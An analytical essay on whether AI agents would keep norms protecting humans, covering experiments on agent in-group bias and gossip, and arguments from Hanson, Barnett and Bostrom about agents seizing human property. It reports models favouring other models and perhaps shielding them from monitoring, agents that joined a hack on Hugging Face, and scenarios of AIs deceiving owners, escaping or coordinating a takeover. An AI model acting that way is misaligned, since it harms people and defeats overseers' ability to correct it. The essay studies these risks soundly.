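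*People v. Hall* fits this account well. Chinese and white miners were competing for gold, and California already taxed foreign miners. Open Casebook's *People v. Hall (1854)* describes the tax as falling selectively on Chinese and Latino miners. Murray called the prospect of Chinese citizenship a present danger. Virginia's assembly limited slaves' movements in 1680 because it feared revolt. Ardagh's argument at The Hague was about soldiers facing an enemy who would not stop.

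Gwern, who doesn't discuss the theory, gives an example that supports it. The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, but it has friendly neighbours, two oceans and the world's strongest military. Gwern suspects that this leniency would vanish if the country were in real danger of invasion.

The Quakers are harder to fit to the safety theory, because they tightened their rules during a war. The 1758 minute records their gratitude that no Quaker was known to have been killed or captured, so they may have felt safer than their neighbours. But if people in a frontier war can count as safe, the theory is difficult to test.

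If AI agents had picked up this response from human writing, the same human power that could encourage them to protect people under the theory could also encourage them to unite against people. People can withhold business or switch agents off, which gives agents a reason to police one another but also makes people a threat.

### Beings that dropped out of the circle

Gwern objects that the expanding circle looks like a steady trend only because its supporters leave out the cases where it shrank. In the ancient world, people sacrificed to gods, consulted their oracles on matters of state and treated the gods' property as sacred. Families fed and remembered their dead. Europeans later ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint, and few people today can name their great-grandparents. Snakes and other animals once held sacred have lost that protection, and modern farming has made life much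 worse for some species. Gwern therefore suggests that the circle has shifted rather than expanded.

One reply is that gods don't exist, so nobody was dropped. Gwern cites C. S. Lewis's point that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which was an advance in knowledge but not in kindness. If supporters of the expanding circle treat each widening as moral progress and each narrowing as the discovery that nobody was there, no evidence could count against their theory. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that the theory is badly tested, not that it is false. One can also accept that gods were never victims and still think that far more of the beings that do exist now matter to people.

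Prisoners are a stronger example because they certainly exist. According to figures that Gwern quotes, the US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American prisons and jails in 2008. Officials received 7,444 allegations that year and confirmed 931, or about one for every 230 victims. In a survey of prisoners who said they had been abused, at least 69% had never told a manager. When officials confirmed abuse by staff, only 3% of those staff were charged or convicted, and 15% kept their jobs. The law protects prisoners from this abuse in every state, but their reports seldom reach anyone who acts on them.

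### The power of those left out

Other accounts credit the excluded group with the widening. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois argued that enslaved people did much to free themselves during the Civil War, by leaving the plantations in what he called a general strike and by joining the Union side, whose army included about 180,000 Black soldiers. On this view, planters' consciences had little to do with the end of slavery in Virginia.

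The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a more general version in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid revolution. A promise of money would have been less convincing, because the poor could threaten revolt only occasionally and would have expected the payments to stop once the threat passed. Suppose a ruler promises 10 a year but pays only when a revolt is possible, which is one year in ten. The promise is then worth an average of 1 a year. A vote is worth more because it still gives the poor influence in the other nine years.

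This account fits the end of slavery in Virginia and helps explain who was admitted at The Hague, where membership was open to states with an army and a recognised government but not to peoples without them. It partly fits California. Black Californians, who had organised conventions and petitions against the ban on their testimony, won the right to testify against white people in 1863, ten years before Chinese Californians did. But Chinese Californians gained that right even though they could not vote.

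The account explains the Quakers poorly and the cattle not at all. In both cases, a few people inside the powerful group took up the cause and could press it in Quaker meetings or in Parliament. Lecky and Singer can explain why these people found the arguments convincing, and Buchanan and Powell can explain why others were sometimes unwilling to listen. These two cases are the most encouraging for humans who might one day have little to offer AI agents, but they also depended most on advocates.

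### When the excluded party is losing power

In the cases where societies widened whose treatment counted, the excluded groups either gained power or had advocates among those who held it. Humans may be losing power, going from making all the rules to depending on agents that do most of the trading and judging. But they would start with their own courts, property and records, which most of the excluded groups in these cases lacked.

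Virginia's earlier laws show how people whose position is already weakening can keep losing rights. Some Black Virginians were free in the 1660s, and enslaved people could own livestock. In 1662 the assembly made a child's freedom depend on the mother's. In 1667 it declared that baptism did not free a slave, which closed off one way of joining the community. It denied free Black women a tax exemption in 1668, barred free Black and Indian people from buying Christian servants in 1670, and forbade slaves to carry weapons in 1680. The 1705 code took the slaves' horses, cattle and hogs and gave the proceeds to the poor of the parish. Each law probably made the next easier to pass, because it left fewer people able to resist.

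Unlike Virginia's planters, however, AI agents are being designed by people, who can try to give them a lasting concern for humans. The nearest precedent may be the founders of endowed institutions, who set rules for successors they would never meet. In 1379 William of Wykeham, the bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered that the college keep only them if the money ran short. The fellows, who choose their own successors, have run the college ever since. According to Richard Dawkins, a fellow quoted by Gwern, the college now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for Wykeham.

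Other bequests have lasted better. Benjamin Franklin left £2,000 to grow for two centuries, and by 1990 it had become about $7 million. Living people stood to benefit from that money and courts would protect it, whereas only Wykeham had much to gain from prayers for his soul. Part of the New College foundation has also flourished. Dawkins calls its choir magnificent, though he does not believe in the souls it was meant to help.

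## How present AI agents treat and judge humans and one another

People are already shaping how AI agents behave towards them, and researchers have begun to measure the results. Most experiments test how an agent treats a human or another agent. Far fewer test how agents respond when somebody else mistreats a human, which is what reputation norms depend on.

### Dividing points between groups

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a version of the minimal-group test that psychologists use on people. They randomly split 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by picking one of 13 columns in a table. The agent received nothing, and the recipients never learned who had made the choice. In one table, column 1 gave the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, column 4 gave them 15 and 9, and the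 middle column gave them 12 each.

The researchers used three tables, which differed in how much an outsider lost for each point a fellow member gained. In a separate condition, all 64 agents formed one group and learned that everyone in the other group was human. The results below show the average column chosen. Column 7 is neutral, and a lower number means agents favoured their own group more.

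| Outsider's loss per point gained by a member | Two members | A member and an outsider | A member and a human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the middle row, the average of 4.17 is close to giving a member 15 points and an outsider 9. Agents favoured members most when outsiders lost the fewest points as a result. When the outsiders were human, agents split the points about equally. Over repeated trials, agents increasingly favoured members over outside agents, while their choices between members and humans moved closer to neutral.

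Wang and colleagues think models pick up favouritism from human writing and also learn a separate norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a human. In line with this, the favouritism came back when the researchers led agents to doubt that the others were human. In the strongest test, the averages for the last two tables fell to 2.88 and 2.22, lower than when the outsiders were agents. A safeguard that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' memory brought the averages back to about 7.

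An agent that deals with others through text often can't tell who is human. If the café's owner in the earlier example ordered supplies through an agent, the supplier's agent might treat her like any other agent. Some researchers have proposed personhood credentials for agents, which could help by showing that a real person could be harmed.

However, the experiment doesn't show that agents side with AI against humans. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each played a pupil at a boarding school. When both groups were made up of agents, the instructions called everyone a student and never mentioned that the other group was AI. One agent gave a member of its own group 19 points and took 14 from an outsider, explaining that it wanted to support a classmate. The agents may therefore have been acting out a school rivalry. The word "human" may also have had its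 effect simply by suggesting that the points would matter to a real person.

### A preference for text written by models

An agent could favour other AI systems without identifying them, just because it prefers their writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. Each pair was actually one item described twice, once by a person and once by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders. The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

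| Item | Choices by models | Choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. The gap suggests that the models were responding to something that matters less to people. The human comparison is weak, though, because it rests on 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item. The gap was also smaller for text by the older GPT-3.5, and there was almost none for its film summaries.

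Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for a model to write for them will lose business, and that humans as a class could gradually lose their place in an economy run by agents. If agents find model-written text more convincing, they may also take a cheated person's own complaint less seriously than a polished denial by the agent responsible. The study didn't test complaints, so this is only a possibility, and a person could avoid the problem by having a model write the complaint.

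In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the same data to test whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The average preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of −0.8 to 4.6. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so the preference seems to be for model-written text in general. Żatuchin, who also works for the company Rankfor.AI, notes that the data could not have revealed a preference of three points or less for a model's own text.

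The reanalysis also shows that, where the records allowed a check, the order of the two texts alone typically determined the choice on about 40% of items. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second film summary nine times in ten.

Research on hiring points to a stronger preference for a model's own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) had models screen résumés. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written over those written by people or by other models, even when the content was equally good. Their preference for their own résumés over human-written ones ranged from 68% to 88%.

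The two results disagree about whether models from different developers share an in-group, but in both, people who write without a model's help are at a disadvantage. Style appears to explain a good part of this. Żatuchin cites research in which rewriting both texts in one style cut a model's preference for its own answers by a third to a half. If style explains most of the bias, models favour humans who write through a model and may not favour agents with an unusual style.

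### Trusting a person's record

Agents that choose partners by reputation also have to judge a track record fairly, whoever it belongs to. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In one of two tests, run in mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model trusted the human more, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model.

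The same models then saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and bet $100 on which would do better next time. One had been right 90% of the time and the other half the time. Although the human was the better predictor in half the trials, the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time in two of them. They had said they trusted people, but they bet on the algorithm even in some trials where the human had the better record.

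When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the new models were much better at picking the stronger predictor. Their choices still leaned slightly towards the algorithm, but the effect was statistically borderline. Their trust ratings, by contrast, had shifted towards the algorithm. On average, they rated humans and algorithms about equally trustworthy, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had.

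This is fairly good news for people with a record, since newer agents seem able to judge it on its merits. It helps less if someone has no record, such as a bystander reporting a fraud. Results from GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini are also a poor guide to agents in late 2026, because a bias that was large in one generation of models had shrunk or even reversed 18 months later.

### Partiality towards other models

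Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that all eight leading models they tested favoured other models without being asked to. A later replication tested whether this was loyalty to AI in particular by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who might be fired and keeping everything else the same. Across four models, favouritism towards the human and towards the AI did not differ significantly.

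The models in the replication therefore seem to have been partial to colleagues, whether human or AI, though the replication could have missed a small difference between the two. That is reassuring for people who work alongside agents, but not for the café's owner, who doesn't. An agent loyal to everyone it worked with might protect a human colleague and still side with the agent that had posted the false reviews, if the two agents had worked together before.

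Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how five newer models (GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) treat other models that need help. In one of seven situations, a model working to a deadline had filled a shared queue with its computing jobs, so an agent that arrived later couldn't run any of its own. In another, an agent posted on a message board that it was struggling with a mathematical proof.

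The models often helped or comforted the other agent, but the rate varied with their relationship to it. When Claude, Gemini and GPT were managing an agent that had received abusive comments, they comforted it in 43% of trials. They offered support in 14% of trials when the agent was a peer having trouble with its work. The kind of distress also differed, so responsibility for the other agent may not fully explain the difference.

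The recipient's identity also affected how the models behaved. Claude and Gemini were kinder to models from their own family, while Grok was less kind to Grok. Averaged over all the situations, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points. When the other agent was also Claude, Claude acknowledged a bias in 10% of trials, denied one in 3%, and usually didn't mention bias at all. Comparing an agent's decisions is therefore a better way to find out whether it favours its own kind than asking it.

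None of the recipients in these situations was human, so the study can't show whether agents care more about one another than about people. Money games allow a more direct comparison. Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the models they tested sent less money to AI agents than to people in a trust game. Kumar and colleagues adapted that game for the models they had trained on invented articles about AI users. They found that the articles changed the amounts sent to unfamiliar people and to users more than the amounts sent to AI agents.

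The effect also appeared in a second model, OLMo. Before any of this training, OLMo sent an unfamiliar person an average of $2.30. It sent $3.40 after training on text describing users as mostly wanting to help others, and $1.10 after training on text describing them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Developers' choice of training text could therefore strengthen or remove the preference for humans that Xie and colleagues observed, perhaps without the developers noticing.

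### Agents that gossip about one another

The experiments so far concern how agents treat others when their own reputation is not at stake. Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, the gossip system mentioned at the start, to test whether agents can build reputations for themselves. After each donation game, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors use these messages and their own memories, rather than an official score, to decide whether to help. They are instructed to maximise their own long-term gains.

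Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models, in communities where no two agents met twice. The first four models in the table answer directly, and the researchers class the other four as reasoning models.

| Model | Help given without gossip | Help given with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, direct | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
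| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen with gossip varied widely between runs. Even so, gossip alone turned populations that never helped anyone into populations that usually did. The reasoning models were also more likely to criticise agents that refused to help, while the others mostly reported refusals neutrally.

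The reasoning models helped strategically. They mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible, if they knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, so that in theory a good reputation could not benefit them. They helped more when the instructions gave future rewards more weight. Some of the other models kept helping even when it left them worse off. Zhu and colleagues see this as a weakness in those models, but a human with nothing to offer would probably do better with an agent that sometimes helps for no return.

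The system also resisted cheats fairly well. When the researchers introduced an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as gossip about it spread. The researchers then introduced two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and gave less weight to messages that didn't fit.

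The communities contained only agents. If humans could also post complaints, the defence against false gossip might protect an agent that cheats them. Suppose an agent deals honestly with every other agent but cheats humans. When a cheated human posts a complaint, each agent that compares it with its own experience will remember only honest dealings, and may dismiss the complaint as malicious. To avoid this, agents would need either to find the complaint credible in itself or to have seen how the accused treats humans.

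Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply if the agents hadn't agreed on what the two marks meant, and with several models it remained lower than with full messages even if they had. The live ERC-8004 registry, which stores a number and up to two short labels, is closer to the 1-or-0 version. If a human gave an agent a low score there, other agents couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had been slow or had stolen from somebody.

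### Language models as judges

Judging how two other parties treated each other is harder than posting a message about one's own treatment. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make such judgments. In their game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. The models were told each player's reputation and what one player had done, and had to approve or disapprove. They judged every combination 50 times, with the neutral labels X and Y in place of "cooperate" and "defect".

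Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in nearly every case, whatever the other players' reputations. This is close to image scoring, the crudest of the norms introduced earlier. Wei and colleagues had worked out that cooperation in such groups is most secure when players with good reputations contribute if both partners also have good reputations, and may withhold if either has a bad one. After the researchers explained that withholding can be justified, the models approved of it more often when both partners had bad reputations, but still in only a minority of cases when just one did. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to be reliable judges.

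A judge that disapproves of every refusal would protect humans who have no standing among agents as much as anyone else, because it doesn't need to know whether the person refused was a member. But the same judge would also disapprove of agents that refuse to deal with an offender. An agent that stopped trading with one known to cheat humans would damage its own reputation, so most agents might keep trading with the cheat.

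That would reduce L, the value of the cooperation an offender loses. In the earlier example, an agent that exploited a fully counted victim gained 2 and lost 6 on average. If only one partner in ten were willing to boycott, the average loss would fall to 0.6, and agents would profit from exploiting humans even though this would still count as bad under the norm.

Models can be much less forgiving when they decide on a punishment themselves. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models watched pairs of players divide $30 and could give up some of their own money to punish an unfair division. Over 60 trials, several of the models punished unfairness about as often as people do. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar game in which models also reported their emotions, and concluded that emotion influenced their decisions to punish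 more than cost did.

These results are an encouraging sign that agents would at least sometimes accept a loss to penalise someone who had wronged a third party. They don't show whether it matters if the third party is a human or an AI. The models judged simulated players, and neither experiment compared human victims with AI victims. Harrell and Traeger made that comparison when they asked people to judge those who had refused to help a bot. Without a similar comparison for AI agents, there is no measured value of w for them.

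The punishment games also required the model to choose, on every trial, between accepting the division and punishing it. An agent in a market usually has another task to finish, and nobody asks it to judge what it has just seen.

### What agents report without being asked

In one situation that Cassel and colleagues devised, a model was managing another agent's work on some software when an automated reviewer left abusive comments about that agent. The manager could comfort the agent, file a complaint about the reviewer, or simply continue with the work. Several models often offered comfort, but none filed a complaint in more than 10% of its trials. In one complaint, Claude objected to the language "regardless of whether the author is a human or an automated agent".

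So a model may show concern for a victim and still do nothing to the offender's reputation. The low reporting rate may partly reflect the offence, since rude comments about code are trivial compared with fraud. But the victim was an agent under the model's supervision, and the model might pay even less attention to a human stranger. If agents reported one offence in ten, q would be at most 0.1 with a single witness. With L at 20, the expected penalty for exploiting a fully counted victim would be at most 2, which would only cancel out the gain of 2 in the example.

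More witnesses would help. If five agents saw the offence and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 41%. Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, however. If one decides that an incident isn't worth reporting, the others probably will too, so five copies may be little more likely than one to produce a report.

Concern for other agents could make an agent less willing to report them. Cassel and colleagues point out that an agent that cares about another's welfare might shield it from monitoring or correction, though nobody has shown that such concern causes shielding. An agent might also keep quiet about an offender to spare it the harm of a bad reputation.

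Agents helped one another at outsiders' expense when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own test scores to try out techniques that others could use. A reputation norm protecting humans would have to work in situations much like this one, in which agents saw other agents wrong a company run by people and some of them helped.

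However, this was a single incident in a test environment where the agents were all working on similar problems. Cassel and colleagues also suggest that the agents may have thought of the whole group as one self, in which case they were not really doing favours for others. The incident doesn't show how independent agents with different owners and customers would react to a stranger's misconduct.

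Posts on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, may not show what agents approve of when left to themselves, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. A popular message calling for kindness to humans, or for the opposite, could be a person's idea. The struggling agent in Cassel and colleagues' experiment posted on a similar channel, but the researchers knew exactly what instructions each agent had.

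Models sometimes introduce ethical rules of their own without being told to. When Cassel and colleagues asked them to design experiments that might distress another model, Claude gave the test subject a way to leave in 29% of the designs that involved impossible tasks, GPT did so in 18% and Gemini in 2%. In 15%, Claude also wrote a message to tell the subject afterwards that it had been in an experiment, much as researchers do with human volunteers. Protective steps were more common when the user described the work as research on AI welfare than when the user gave no reason. The models were applying a human standard to AI, which suggests that agents can extend a norm from one group to the other. But whether they applied it varied a good deal with the model and the wording of the request.

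### Rules that developers write

Developers can try to give AI agents a duty to report rogue behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to tell the people it works for about rogue behaviour by any AI system, including itself, even if they haven't asked. Anthropic also wants Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation.

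These are different kinds of rule. Consideration for the other side governs Claude's own conduct, and a model could follow it perfectly without thinking less of an agent that didn't. Wang and colleagues' agents may have learned something similar, since they treated humans fairly in a setting where nobody could reward or punish them for it. Such training would make people safer if every agent had it, but w could still be zero, and then an agent without the training could cheat humans and lose no business.

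The duty to report comes closer to in-group policing because it concerns other AI systems' behavior, but the reports go to people, not to the agents that will later choose whether to deal with the offender. A developer or operator who received a report could correct the offending agent or switch it off, which may protect people better than a bad rating would. If the offender belonged to another company, the recipient might have no power over it and no reason to pass the report on.

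The word "rogue" also limits the duty to report, because it refers mainly to AI that acts outside human control. The agent that posted false reviews of the café was doing what its client paid for, so another agent could reasonably conclude that this was ordinary dishonesty, which it had no duty to report. The duty probably wouldn't cover the abusive reviewer in Cassel and colleagues' experiment either. That may be one reason Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, rarely filed a complaint.

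## Whether agents would keep a norm that protects humans

Suppose developers succeed, and AI agents start out with a norm that counts how they treat humans, so an agent known to exploit people loses business with other agents. People can retrain any agents that stop following the norm while they still control them. Later, agents may do most of the judging, and newer agents may have replaced the ones people trained. Several writers have argued that even then, agents would have selfish reasons to leave people and their property alone.

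### Law that agents need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether future AIs share their values and more about whether they share their laws. *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots applied the same law to people as to one another, people could live comfortably on their savings.

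The robots might prefer to take the savings. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson points out that most of us could already take the savings of retirees, or of everyone over 100, and asks why we don't. Katja Grace answers in more detail in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. Their combined argument, applied to agents, has five steps.

1. Agents rely on law and property to keep the peace among themselves.
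2. A few agents could not seize human property alone, because the law-abiding majority would punish them. A majority would have to join in.
3. Organising a majority is dangerous, since anyone who hears of the plan can report it.
4. A successful seizure would make the next one easier, and some of the agents that joined the first might be victims of the second.
5. Most agents would therefore rather leave human property alone.

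The second step requires many agents of roughly similar power. Grace notes that if three agents were as powerful as everyone else combined, they would find it much easier to organise a takeover than millions would. The step does not require humans to have any power, provided that enough powerful agents uphold the law.

The third step may be weaker for AI agents than for people. Human plotters have to approach one another, and each approach risks exposure. But thousands of copies of one model might all conclude that it was time to act without sending any messages that someone could intercept.

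The argument depends most on its fourth step, which can hold even if agents have little fear of losing their own property. Suppose an agent owns property worth 100 and would gain 1 from its share of what humans own. If the seizure raised the agent's chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, the agent would be better off without it. The gain is smaller if humans own less, so their poverty gives them some protection. But agents with little property have the least reason to object to the seizure. An agent that owns only 2 would gain from it unless its risk rose by 50 points.

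### An obvious place to stop

This argument depends on agents expecting one seizure to lead to others, and Grace sees a serious problem with that assumption. When a society has one very clear division, the stronger side can coordinate without plotting, because each member expects the rest to take the same side. If agents took only human property, no equally clear line would mark out the next victims, so agents might reasonably treat the seizure as a special case that wouldn't be repeated. In the example above, if the risk rose by only 0.2 percentage points, an agent with property worth 100 would gain 1 and lose 0.2 on average.

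History gives this objection a good deal of support. Virginia's courts kept protecting planters' property for generations after the assembly took slaves' livestock in 1705. California did extend its ban on testimony from Black and Native American witnesses to Chinese witnesses, but Chinese people also had little power, and white men had no reason to fear that the ban would reach them next.

The agents nearest the line would therefore have the most to fear, such as obsolete agents, agents that work closely with people, and any mixtures of human and machine. Grace suggests that people would be safer if there were a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, because this would blur the line. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) also recommends that people and robots live intermingled, under institutions that treat them as similarly as possible. In a 1994 essay about computer copies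 of human minds, Hanson observed that short people don't rise up against tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall.

Agents could also do people great harm without breaking any law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that older generations protect themselves with retirement and bequest contracts, paying younger ones to preserve their loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear of undermining contracts in general, though Hanson accepts that this might not work in every scenario. A reader commenting on the post imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and suggests that inflation could wipe out people's savings. Neither would break a contract, so people would need some say in making the law as well as protection under it.

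The argument is also better at explaining why agents wouldn't rob all humans at once than why they would punish one agent for a small fraud. False reviews of a café, for example, don't threaten the institution of property, so agents could tolerate any number of them and still trust their contracts with one another.

### Giving agents rights to protect

A related proposal is to bring AIs into the human legal system early. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They recommend giving AIs basic private rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, similar to those of corporations.

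Barnett builds on this in *Consider granting AIs freedom* with the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If the AI is about as capable as a human and cannot own anything, it has reason to deceive its owners or escape. But if it can earn money and buy paperclips, theft becomes a poor strategy, because anyone who catches it may shut it down and end its production. The AI would then obey the law even though it cares about nobody.

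A critic in the discussion below Barnett's essay replies that the same selfish reasoning could lead AIs to take what humans own. If AIs don't care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to do this, and very capable AIs should be able to reach such an agreement. Barnett had cited another argument by James Fearon, that rational parties usually have a bargain available that is better for both than war. The critic accepts that there would be a bargain but expects it to be extortion. As the AIs had less to lose from war and people had less to offer, the terms would get steadily worse for people.

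Barnett and the critic also disagree about why people obey norms. The critic thinks nearly everybody has an inborn wish for the approval of people they respect, and that this keeps police and judges mostly honest. In a population without that wish, someone would have to watch every enforcer too. Barnett replies that people arrived at property and contract law by trial and error, and that agents with the same problems would probably arrive at similar rules. That seems a good reason to expect contract law among agents, but it doesn't show that the rules would cover humans, whom agents might no longer need as trading partners.

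*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more optimistic. It models a selfish AI that is far stronger than people but still prefers trade or moderate taxation to plunder. But once people can no longer impose sanctions, each version of this result depends on the AI wanting what people will produce in the future.

### Agents that expect to be surpassed

Barnett gives a short version of the successor argument in the same discussion. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves. Similarly, today's AIs may one day be as weak compared with newer AIs as humans are compared with them. They could therefore want a norm against harming less capable agents, and humans would benefit from it whether or not they produced anything.

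This assumes that agents expect stronger successors. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have strong reasons not to. If such AIs also stopped others from building stronger systems, they would never become the weaker party and would not need the norm. In a competitive market, though, an agent could hardly count on every rival developer to stop.

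The agent must also have something to lose after its successors arrive, such as lasting property or a long-term goal like running a charity for a century. An agent that exists to complete a single contract has nothing at stake once the contract ends.

The hardest assumption to defend is that an agent's conduct now affects how its successors behave later. Let s be the chance that stronger successors arrive while the agent still has something to lose, and B the value of being protected from them. Let i be the amount by which honouring the norm today raises the chance of that protection, and h the cost of honouring it. A selfish agent honours the norm only if

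s × i × B > h.

If s is 0.9, B is 50 and h is 2, the agent needs an i of more than about 0.044. A single agent among millions can't expect nearly that much influence over what later generations do. It would do better to cheat a human today and hope that everyone else keeps the norm.

Barnett's argument is more persuasive about decisions that agents make together. If most agents had to agree before anyone could seize human property, each would be helping to choose a rule that would apply to it in its own old age, and i could be large. So the successor argument, like the argument from law, gives people more reason to expect protection from mass seizure than from ordinary cheating.

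The last generation also poses a problem, because agents that knew nothing could surpass them would have no selfish reason to protect the weak. If the generation before foresaw this, it would expect no protection and so would have no reason to set an example either. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the present one. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment behaved similarly, mostly refusing to help when they knew when the game would end. The argument would still hold if agents were uncertain which generation was the last.

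### Old agents that rely on code and contracts

Even if agents want protection from their successors, they may not need to protect humans to get it. They could adopt a norm that protects old agents but not humans. People don't treat protecting the elderly as a reason to protect every less capable creature, such as farm animals.

Barnett expects humans to do better than animals because they can negotiate, keep agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. These abilities make humans easier to include in the norm, but they don't give an agent worried about its own future a reason to include them.

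Agents might also trust code and contracts more than precedent. An agent could put its savings into a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases money only under set conditions. It could pay newer agents to look after its interests, with a third party holding the payment, or help design its successor and try to make it loyal. These arrangements would protect the agent but not humans who weren't part of the deal.

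These methods have limits too, because successors would control the computers that run the code. If most of them agreed to ignore a smart contract, the old agent would have nobody to appeal to. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. If so, old agents couldn't rely on a successor's word and would need a wider legal order to enforce their contracts. That brings back Hanson's argument and the question of whether the legal order would cover humans.

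Better technology for enforcing contracts would therefore tend to weaken the successor argument. It would help people who could buy the same protection, which is roughly what Hanson's retirement contracts are meant to offer. The café's owner has no contract with the agent that posted the false reviews, so the technology would not help her.

### Observers from beyond Earth

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) raises the possibility of norms that apply more widely than those of any society on Earth. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has most influence at the scale of the cosmos. It might include advanced alien civilisations, a god, superintelligences that people have yet to build, or, if our world is a computer simulation, those who run it. Such beings may have norms for dealing with one another, much as countries do.

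Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what these norms are. It could follow them out of prudence, if it expected the host to affect its interests, or from moral motives, if it had any. An agent that exploited humans might then have to consider how a much larger group than its trading partners would respond.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the norms would protect humans. His paper is mainly about what kind of AI people should build, and he warns that caring only about the human species may be objectionable. He also mentions that more powerful civilisations may have more say over the norms. A host dominated by such civilisations might care no more about people than Virginia's assembly cared about slaves.

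*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues more directly for human survival. Even an AI that cared nothing for people might preserve them if it saw some chance of later meeting observers, such as aliens, their AIs or the operators of a simulation. Suppose that sparing humanity uses a millionth of the AI's resources, and that observers who disapproved of its killing humanity would take a tenth of them. The AI should spare humanity if it puts the chance of meeting such observers above one in 100,000.

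With probabilities that small, however, the argument can also support spending nothing on humans. Observers who despised waste might penalise an AI for spending anything on them, and the AI would have little evidence about which kind of observer was more likely. An AI that felt watched might also treat only other AIs better, much as the students in Mifune and colleagues' experiment were noticeably fairer only to their own group.

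*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a critique of Bostrom's paper, agrees that preserving humanity would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale. It adds that this probably matters only if the AI thinks other powerful minds with preferences about the whole universe quite likely exist. It also separates norms, which several parties uphold together, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule and gives up almost nothing to do so. If one civilisation were far stronger than the rest, its wishes would be commands, and an AI could not infer them from how equals cooperate.

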